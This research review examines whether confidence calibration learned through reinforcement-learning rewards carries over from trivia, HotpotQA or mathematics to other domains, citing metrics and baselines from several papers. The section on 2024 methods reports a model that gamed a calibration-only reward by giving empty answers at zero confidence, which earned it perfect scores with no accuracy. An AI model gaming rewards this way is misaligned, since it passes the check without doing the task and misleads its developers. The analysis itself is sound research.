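# Whether calibration learned through confidence rewards carries over to new domains

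## What a confidence reward trains and how transfer is measured

A large language model can write, along with its answer, the probability that the answer is correct. This is called verbalized confidence. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model might reply "Canberra, confidence 0.95". The number is useful only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.7, for instance, are correct.

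Without special training, models tend to overstate their confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions from 0 to 10. It mostly chose 8 or above but got about 63% of the questions right. Several groups have since tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The program has to be able to mark the answers, so the training questions are usually mathematics or short factual questions. Users ask about many other subjects, and a model whose confidence is well calibrated on algebra may not be well calibrated on medicine.

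Researchers began training models to state their confidence shortly before they used reinforcement learning to do it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to attach a probability to its answers on arithmetic problems. They wanted a written number rather than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, because when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the claim is nearly certain. They used supervised training, with the model's measured accuracy on each type of problem as the target, and noted that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled. A proper scoring rule grades a probability forecast so that the expected grade is best when the forecast equals the true chance.

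### Why right-or-wrong scoring leaves the number free

The standard way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a more general reward, which is f(q) when the answer is right and g(q) when it is wrong, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). Under RLVR, f is always 1 and g is always 0, so the expected reward is p whatever the value of q, and the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

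The same scoring discourages a model from declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is the best strategy under any right-or-wrong scoring, since "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess sometimes earns 1. Their example is SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong on more than three quarters, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

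The formula predicts only that the model will be indifferent about q, but in practice the result is overconfidence. When Tan and colleagues compared correctness-only training with a range of rewards that depend on q, the correctness-only models were the most overconfident. A likely reason is that models already tend to write high numbers before this training, and RLVR does nothing to discourage this.

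### The two rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add such pressure by subtracting a penalty from the RLVR reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With correctness equal to 1 or 0, the reward is

R = correctness − (q − correctness)².

A correct answer at confidence 1 earns 1, and a wrong answer at confidence 1 earns −1. At confidence 0 both earn 0.

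Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a logarithmic reward instead: ln(q) if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. They clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This reward has no separate term for correctness. A reward for calibration alone can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose with zero confidence, so they generate the answer first, hold it fixed, and train only how the model writes its confidence.

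Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the RLCR reward is 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is 0.7 × 0.99 − 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.45. The table repeats this calculation for other stated confidences.

| Stated confidence q | Expected RLVR reward | Expected RLCR reward | Expected logarithmic reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
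| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.073 (clipped to 0.999) |

Both expected rewards peak at q = 0.7 when p = 0.7, and the same holds for any other value of p. The slope of the expected RLCR reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive below p and negative above it. For the logarithmic reward the slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. When p = 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected RLCR reward by 0.04. The expected logarithmic reward falls nearly twice as much at 0.9 as at 0.5, and the penalty is severe near certainty.

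RLCR also has to reward the model for choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. When q equals p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so an answer with a 0.7 chance of being correct has a higher expected reward (0.49) than one with a 0.5 chance (0.25). Damani and colleagues prove both properties in general.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an equivalent reward from how users act on the model's stated confidence, q. Users differ in their tolerance for error, and each accepts an answer only if q reaches some threshold t. The model earns 1 for an accepted right answer, 0 for an accepted wrong one, and t when the user discards the answer. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q + (1 − q²)/2 and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Both equal half the RLCR reward plus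 one half. So a model that maximizes the RLCR reward also does as well as it can, on average, for users whose thresholds its developers do not know.

### Measuring the result

Most papers on confidence rewards report expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Eight invented answers can show how these metrics work.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct | Squared error |
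| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| D | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| E | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| F | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| G | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| H | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 1.42 / 8, or about 0.18. Lower is better. It is the same quantity that RLCR subtracts during training, averaged over a test set.

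ECE sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. At 0.9 the model was right three times in four, a gap of 0.15. At 0.5 it was right half the time, a gap of zero. At 0.2 it was never right, a gap of 0.2. The weighted average is (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.125. Damani and colleagues use ten bins and weight them by size, while Lin and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Because binning varies, small differences in calibration error between papers mean little. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Tan and colleagues report accuracy minus average confidence. Here that is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence.

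AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table's four correct and four incorrect answers form sixteen pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in eleven pairs and ties in four, so the AUROC is (11 + 2) / 16, or about 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance.

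AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the table leaves AUROC at 0.81 but raises ECE from 0.125 to about 0.24. As Lin and colleagues point out, the Brier score mixes ordering and calibration, so a perfectly calibrated model still has a Brier score above zero unless it is always certain and always right.

### Where the proof stops

Training maximizes the average reward over a particular set of questions. The proof establishes which report is best for an answer with a given chance p of being right. But the model has no direct access to p and must estimate it, and the proof does not cover how it will do so on a question unlike any in that set.

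A written answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense there is no probability of correctness, p, to observe. Damani and colleagues treat p as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information and computation. A workable reading of p is the share of right answers among cases the model cannot tell apart. On that reading, the model has to learn to map cues in the question, its own reasoning, or its internal state to a number, and many different mappings can earn the same reward in training.

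A hypothetical model trained on mathematics gets 80% of its short solutions right and 40% of its long ones. If length is the only cue it learns to use, the best it can do is report 0.8 confidence after a short solution and 0.4 after a long one, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the training questions. When it is then asked about obscure historical dates, it answers briefly and is right only 20% of the time, but it still reports 0.8 confidence. If it had learned to use some internal sign of whether it knows the answer, its reported confidence might have fallen with its accuracy.

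So the theorem doesn't establish whether calibration transfers. That depends on which cues the model learned, which only tests on other questions can show. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes a similar point about RLCR: the guarantee holds in expectation under the true data distribution and assumes that optimization reaches the global optimum, so developers still have to check calibration on held-out data. Older supervised work gives some reason for hope, since Lin and colleagues found that superficial cues, such as the size of the integers in a problem, could not explain GPT-3's performance. But Damani and colleagues concede that calibration error outside the training domain is often high even after RLCR.

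### What changes between training and test

Papers usually call test questions in-domain if they come from the same source as the training questions and out-of-domain if they come from other datasets. The out-of-domain label covers several kinds of change, which can affect confidence differently.

The most obvious difference between training and test domains is subject. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a variant of RLCR that also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning, trains on mathematics problems from the Big-Math collection and tests on benchmarks including GPQA (graduate-level science), SimpleQA and TriviaQA. A model can get a mathematics problem wrong through a calculation error, but it mostly gets trivia wrong because it doesn't know the fact, so the signs that an answer is likely to be wrong may differ.

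The answer format can also change between training and testing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues train on open trivia questions and test on multiple-choice questions about common sense and medicine. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but almost never on an open question, so the lowest sensible confidence depends on the format. They also test on questions with several correct answers, where the model must give a separate confidence for each. They accept a trivia answer if its words overlap enough with the reference, but require an exact match on multiple choice.

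Domains also differ in how much reasoning comes before the confidence score. Damani and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per response when training on mathematics. They allow 1,536 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, because it needs much less reasoning. A model trained on HotpotQA may have to judge a far longer chain of steps on a hard mathematics problem than it usually saw in training.

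The model's accuracy can also change with any of these. Lin and colleagues distinguished this from the change in content. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy across tasks was 21%, and one of their tests used questions with several valid answers, where the median was 65%. To stay calibrated on that test, the model had to raise its average confidence a great deal, as well as handle new concepts such as prime numbers. Accuracy can also change within a single subject. Lee and Lee count six mathematics sets as in-distribution, from the school problems of GSM8K to the contest problems of AIME, though the training questions come only from Big-Math.

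### A model that always gives the same number

A change in accuracy can raise or lower a calibration score even if the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are wrong. To see how much, consider a constant-confidence baseline: a hypothetical model that writes the same confidence c for every question. Let its accuracy on some test be a. A fraction a of its answers are right, and each has a squared error of (1 − c)². The remaining 1 − a are wrong, and each has a squared error of c². So

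Brier score = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = a − 2ac + c² = a(1 − a) + (c − a)².

The first term depends only on accuracy. It is largest at a = 0.5 and shrinks as the model becomes nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The second term is the squared gap between the constant and the accuracy. All the answers fall into a single bin, so ECE is the absolute gap, not squared. Right and wrong answers all get the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

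| Accuracy a, with c = 0.6 | a(1 − a) | (c − a)² | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A model that always reports 60% confidence has a perfect ECE on questions it gets right 60% of the time. On easier questions, where its accuracy is 90%, its ECE worsens from 0 to 0.3 while its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.18. Calibration seems to collapse by the first measure and confidence seems to improve by the second, even though the model behaves the same way on both sets of questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues warn that steady moderate confidence can give a good ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues found a version of this on CommonsenseQA, where uniformly high confidence happened to match an accuracy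 of about 90%.

The formula gives two baselines for judging transfer. The first sets c to the accuracy on the new questions, which gives a(1 − a), the best Brier score any constant confidence can reach. This baseline is demanding because nobody knows the new accuracy in advance. Lin and colleagues used an easier one. They chose the constant that scored best on the training questions and kept it for the test questions, so its calibration error was the difference in accuracy between the two sets. A model that cannot beat this second baseline on a given measure has shown no useful transfer on that measure, even if it does much better than a model trained with RLVR.

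## From short factual questions to other subjects

Researchers first trained models on short factual questions and tested transfer on one extra dataset or none. In most of the later, broader tests, models keep some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on new questions, but their overall confidence is often too high or too low.

### Methods from 2024

*SaySelf*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), already contained much of the later method. Earlier training methods gave only a binary confidence or one estimate for a whole group of questions. Xu and colleagues wanted a finer estimate for each answer, with a rationale in which the model reflects on it. They fine-tuned the model on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score.

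SaySelf's reward has no term for correctness, and its tests did not include tasks that need long reasoning, as Damani and colleagues point out. They tried an adaptation of the reward, not SaySelf itself, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that RLVR had already trained to reason, and applied it to the whole output. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA and the other test sets, it had a perfect ECE and Brier score of 0 and an accuracy of 0.

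Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a listener's judgments to train for calibration. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second model, the listener, read each response with the answer blanked out, so that it had to go by the phrasing, and gave a probability of accepting the answer. The researchers ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected equally highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. They used about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better response in each pair over the worse one.

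LACIE uses preference training, not reinforcement learning with a confidence reward. It calibrates the listener's confidence, which may rest on a number, a hedge or an authoritative tone. On 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions, training Mistral-7B raised the AUROC of the listener's confidence from 0.54 to 0.74, but ECE fell only from 0.15 to 0.12. For Llama3-70B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.80 and ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.14. The training also helped human listeners, at least in a small test with five annotators and just under 80 answers from each version of Mistral-7B. They accepted 17 wrong answers after training, compared with 32 before, and about as many right ones (30 and 31).

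Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested transfer on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model rates how truthful and how informative each answer is.

| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Preference training on correctness alone | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| LACIE | 0.55 | 0.90 |

A model can become more truthful by declining to answer, so a gain in truthfulness isn't necessarily a gain in calibration. On TriviaQA, the LACIE-trained Mistral-7B declined about a quarter of the questions, up from under 1%, although its training data contained no examples of declining. But "I don't know" generally scores zero for informativeness, which fell by only 9 points while truthfulness rose by 28, so extra refusals can explain at most about a third of the gain. Training on correctness alone produced 12 of the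 28 points, and the other 16 can be attributed to the listener. This is decent evidence that something useful carried over to a new set of factual questions, but there is no ECE to compare with later work.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines a different source of overconfidence, the reward models that learn from human preferences and are used to train chatbots. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that standard reward models favour answers that express high confidence, and proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, that favour answers whose confidence matches their correctness. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared the methods on TriviaQA, neither correction made much difference. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.326 and 0.53 for PPO-M and 0.361 and 0.54 for PPO-C. They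 ran the comparison to show the merits of their own method, so it is only weak evidence against the other two, but it gives no sign that correcting the preference reward helps on trivia.

### From trivia to medicine and common sense

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues train the model only on the confidence score it writes after a fixed answer. The state is the question, the answer and any part of the score written so far, and each action is the next token of the score. The program scales the reward to run from −1 to 1 and penalizes an output in the wrong format by 3.

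Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training, although training could have changed the answers because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence score. On the same dataset, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

The team then tested the trained model on multiple-choice questions from two datasets it had not trained on, MedQA (medical exams) and CommonsenseQA. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

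| Test set | Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Untrained | 0.448 [0.420, 0.475] | 0.508 [0.480, 0.534] | 0.507 |
| MedQA | Trained on TriviaQA | 0.115 [0.089, 0.141] | 0.665 [0.636, 0.695] | 0.516 |
| CommonsenseQA | Untrained | 0.282 [0.221, 0.342] | 0.543 [0.474, 0.607] | 0.686 |
| CommonsenseQA | Trained on TriviaQA | 0.293 [0.269, 0.318] | 0.639 [0.607, 0.672] | 0.716 |

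On MedQA, the intervals for both ECE and AUROC are far apart, so chance can't explain the improvement. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained model's ECE interval contains the trained model's, so there is no evidence that ECE changed. The two AUROC intervals share only an endpoint, 0.607.

The two similar ECEs on CommonsenseQA probably come from opposite errors. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE cannot exceed 1 minus its accuracy, because no confidence can exceed 1. The trained model's ECE is 0.293, which is above that limit of 0.284, so at least some of its error must be underconfidence. The untrained model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or above on trivia, and if it did the same here, its error was mostly overconfidence. In that case, training lowered the model's confidence on CommonsenseQA too far for questions it finds fairly easy.

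The intervals also suggest a problem with the comparison. The untrained model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA has an interval of 0.628 to 0.744, about the width expected from 240 answers. The trained model's interval is less than half as wide, which implies about 1,300 answers. Perhaps the untrained model often failed to give an answer and a confidence in a form the program could read. If so, its 0.282 describes only a subset of the questions, and the figure for the full set could be better or worse.

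The MedQA result is less impressive when compared with a constant-confidence baseline. Suppose a model learned only its own accuracy on TriviaQA from the training and wrote 0.63 after every answer. Its ECE would be 0.115 on MedQA, the same as the trained model's, and 0.085 on CommonsenseQA, far better than the trained model's. So the large fall in ECE on MedQA may only reflect a general lowering of confidence to a level that happened to suit the new questions. This can't explain the trained model's AUROC, because constant confidence scores 0.5. A modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did transfer, but it was much weaker than on trivia, where the model's AUROC reached 0.86.

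The transfer figures come from Llama 3 8B. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied the same training to Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, ECE on TriviaQA ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, so the training doesn't guarantee near-perfect calibration in other models, even in the training domain. The answer format also changed with the subject, though the model kept part of its calibration on questions with several correct answers.

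### Training on questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues introduced uncertainty into training by removing useful paragraphs from some of the questions. A standard HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs: two that contain the facts needed for the answer and eight distractors on related subjects. They cut this to eight paragraphs, keeping both useful paragraphs in a third of the questions, one in another third, and none in the rest. They trained on 20,000 such questions and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

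One of their examples is a question about the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*. All eight paragraphs describe other films he appeared in, and none gives his nationality. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, based on his work in French and Italian films. Its output included a note that the text had no direct information. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the program marked this wrong. The untrained model answered "Italian" with a confidence of 0.8.

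The "in-distribution" test differs slightly from the training set. It uses 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both useful paragraphs present and two distractors removed. The out-of-domain figures are averages over six datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). All models in the table start from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
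| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the RLVR row, ECE equals 1 minus accuracy on both sides of the table, and AUROC is exactly 0.5. This pattern indicates that the model writes a confidence of almost 100% after every answer. Its calibration seems better on HotpotQA only because it gets more of those questions right. The comparison is slightly unfair to RLVR, which was not trained to write a confidence. Damani and colleagues obtained one by appending an unfinished sentence about the model's confidence to its output and letting the model complete it.

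RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is about as low as the measure can go with 1,000 questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly that much from chance differences between confidence and accuracy within each bin. ECE was higher, at 0.08, on 500 held-out questions with paragraphs missing, even though these were built like the training set. Part of the difference is noise, since having fewer questions inflates ECE. AUROC was better on the questions with missing paragraphs, at 0.80 compared with 0.69 on the ordinary ones. This would make sense if the model had learned to detect missing evidence, because that cue separates answerable from unanswerable questions very well but is no help when every question comes with its evidence.

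On trivia, science and mathematics, the model's discrimination was 0.68, almost the same as its 0.69 on ordinary HotpotQA questions but below its 0.80 on questions like those in training. It kept a fair amount of its discrimination even though most questions in these subjects come with no paragraphs, so it must have learned more than to check whether the supporting text is there.

Calibration carried over less well. RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 was less than half of RLVR's, but RLVR is a weak baseline. A model that always stated 0.44 confidence, RLCR's accuracy on questions like those in training, would have an average ECE of about 0.24 and an average Brier score of about 0.26 on the same six datasets. RLCR beat that constant narrowly on ECE and more clearly on the Brier score, which also credits discrimination and averaged 0.21 for RLCR. Results varied widely between datasets, mostly with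 how hard each one was for the model.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences in different answers are consistent. They sampled many answers to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the sum shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's sums cluster tightly around 1. On the new datasets, they tend to exceed 1 because the model gives high confidence to contradictory answers, but the excess is smaller than RLVR's.

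### Other base models and other rewards

Results from a single base model are weak evidence, so Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which comes from a different model family, and on the newer Qwen3-8B.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B, before training | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
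| OLMo-2-7B, RLVR | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| OLMo-2-7B, RLCR | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

As in the main experiment, OLMo-2's calibration improves greatly on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar datasets, but its ECE is worse on the unfamiliar ones. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B is better calibrated on the unfamiliar datasets (ECE 0.17) than on HotpotQA (0.23). This gap most likely comes from the test sets rather than from how the learning transferred, because it was there before any training (0.28 on the unfamiliar datasets and 0.34 on HotpotQA) and is about as wide after RLVR.

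Strict marking may be part of it. HotpotQA answers must match the reference word for word, while the other datasets are marked by another model or by a program that checks mathematical equivalence. After RLVR or RLCR, all three base models score between 61% and 63% on HotpotQA, whatever their starting scores, which hints that they are limited mostly by something other than knowledge. A model that has found the right fact can't easily predict that its wording will be marked wrong. This would also explain why both models in the table discriminate worse on HotpotQA than on the other datasets, but Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

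They tested two changes to the reward. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, while keeping the term for correctness, barely affected transfer. Average ECE on the other datasets stayed at 0.21 and AUROC was 0.67. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 59.5%. The choice between the two scoring rules therefore seems to matter little for how well calibration transfers, at least with this model and this data.

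The second change comes closer to *Rewarding Doubt*. They took the finished RLVR model and used a calibration reward to train only the text that follows the answer, leaving its reasoning and answers unchanged. The resulting model had an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on the other datasets, not far behind RLCR. But its AUROC was only 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on the others, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.24, which a model with 62% accuracy would get by stating a confidence of 0.62 every time.

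Damani and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. An RLVR model may be a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs have become too uniform. Learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other. A model whose accuracy keeps improving may also have to keep revising its confidence, which would make the learning more robust. The *Rewarding Doubt* results favour the first explanation. That training didn't cover the answers either, and the model still reached an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA, so leaving the answers untrained can't be the whole problem.

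### Learning when to decline

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this in retrieval-augmented question answering. A search system supplies five Wikipedia passages with each question, and the model either gives a short answer or writes "I don't know".

Their reward measures confidence, c, as the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, not as a confidence the model states. A right answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −1 − 0.5c², so the reward for a confident error can be as low as −1.5. To set the reward for declining, they sample 32 responses per question and count the right and wrong answers among those that did not decline. From these counts, and the starting assumption that every accuracy is equally likely, they compute the probability q that the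 model's true accuracy on the question is below one half. Declining earns 0.5(2q − 1), which is negative if the other attempts were mostly right. With one right answer and three wrong ones, q is 0.81 and declining earns 0.31.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The datasets were TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of factual questions with short answers. Instead of ECE, they report effective reliability, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declined questions count as zero, and scores range from −100 to 100.

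| Training set | Tested on NQ | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompt only) | −9.1 | 27.4 | −11.6 |
| NQ | 14.4 | above 0 | above 0 |
| TriviaQA | 9.7 | 45.9 | −1.4 |
| HotpotQA | above 0 | above 0 | 5.1 |

Training on TriviaQA improved the model's NQ score by about four fifths as much as training on NQ itself did. On HotpotQA, the corresponding figure was about three fifths, and the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. For the other two training sets, a positive score on NQ or HotpotQA shows improvement, because the untrained model scores below zero on both. On TriviaQA, the untrained model already scores 27.4, so a score above 0 could still be a decline.

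The behaviour behind these scores does depend to some extent on which questions the model can answer. On NQ, the prompted model answered about 27% of the questions correctly, got 37% wrong and declined the rest. Training on NQ taught it to withhold most of its wrong answers while losing almost no right ones. It then answered 27% correctly, got 12% wrong and declined 61%.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence term and kept the reward for declining, average effective reliability for Llama 3 8B fell only from 21.8 to 21.5. TruthRL, an existing method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, averaged 21.9. These averages come from models tested on the dataset they trained on. They suggest that most of the effect comes from penalizing wrong answers and letting the model decline to avoid the penalty. The positive transfer in the grid may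 therefore be weak evidence about confidence rewards in particular.

Zhang and colleagues report ECE for models tested on the dataset they were trained on, using token probability as the confidence and counting only answered questions. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.193 on NQ, from 0.147 to 0.133 on TriviaQA and from 0.433 to 0.348 on HotpotQA. So even on the dataset it was trained on, a model can learn to decline sensibly while the probabilities behind its answers remain badly calibrated. Damani and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 0.5 for declining and then asked it for a confidence on every question. Its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the six other datasets. They point out that such a reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold, not to distinguish a 60% chance from a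 95% one.

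## From mathematics to other subjects

Damani and colleagues repeated their RLCR experiment with mathematics instead of HotpotQA to see whether confidence learned on calculations carries over to factual questions.

They drew on Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. They kept problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved no more than 70% of the time, so that few would be trivially easy. They also kept only problems with numerical answers, because they had found that errors in marking could make training unstable. This left 15,000 problems. The base model was again Qwen2.5-7B.

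The mathematics results below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 held-out Big-Math problems. The results for other subjects are averages over TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA and HotpotQA.

| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
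| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLVR lowered ECE on mathematics, mostly because the model got more problems right while remaining very confident. On the other subjects, its accuracy also rose, but its ECE got slightly worse. RLCR's ECE on those subjects was about half that of RLVR (0.25 compared with 0.49), and its accuracy was less than two points lower.

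The result looks much weaker when compared with a constant-confidence baseline. RLCR's accuracy on the held-out Big-Math problems was 69%. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.69 for every answer, its average ECE on the five other datasets would have been 0.26 and its average Brier score 0.28. RLCR's actual figures were 0.25 and 0.28. So nearly all of its advantage over RLVR could have come from learning one number, its typical accuracy on the training problems. The AUROC of 0.60 shows that some ability to rank answers carried over, but too little to improve the Brier score over the baseline's.

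The same baseline also has an average ECE of 0.10 on the three mathematics sets, equal to RLCR's. But RLCR has the better Brier score on those sets (0.17 compared with 0.20), and its AUROC on the held-out Big-Math problems is 0.73. The RLCR model learned something about which of its mathematics answers were wrong, but much less of that was useful outside mathematics.

### Comparing the two training subjects

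After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average out-of-domain ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.25 after training on Big-Math. These averages can't show which subject is better to train on, because they cover different tests. The HotpotQA average includes GSM8K and MATH-500, which are in-domain for the model trained on mathematics. The Big-Math average has HotpotQA in their place. Even the untrained base model has an ECE of 0.40 on one set of tests and 0.45 on the other.

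Four datasets were out-of-domain for both models: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA. Averaging the published results over just these four gives a fairer comparison.

| RLCR trained on | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 51.4% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Big-Math | 51.6% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The two models are equally accurate, and the one trained on HotpotQA is better on every other measure. But almost all of the difference in ECE comes from SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that each model answers correctly only 12% of the time. ECE on SimpleQA is 0.34 after HotpotQA training and 0.54 after Big-Math training. Without SimpleQA, the average ECEs are 0.17 and 0.18.

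One plausible reason is that a third of the HotpotQA training questions came with no useful paragraph, which gave the model practice at noticing that it lacked a fact, practice that solvable mathematics problems don't provide. Damani and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the mathematics run also used fewer questions, a learning rate five times as high, and a shorter prompt with less guidance on how to discuss uncertainty.

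The results in the opposite direction, from HotpotQA to mathematics, are more surprising. On GSM8K, the model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for the model trained on mathematics, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On MATH-500 the figures were 0.72 and 0.67, a difference within the margin of error. So a model whose confidence training contained no mathematics problems distinguished its right and wrong mathematics answers at least as well as a model trained only on mathematics. It also made more mistakes, especially on MATH-500, and some of these may have been easy to recognize, which would raise its AUROC. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns calibration separately for each subject.

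### The habit of answering with a number

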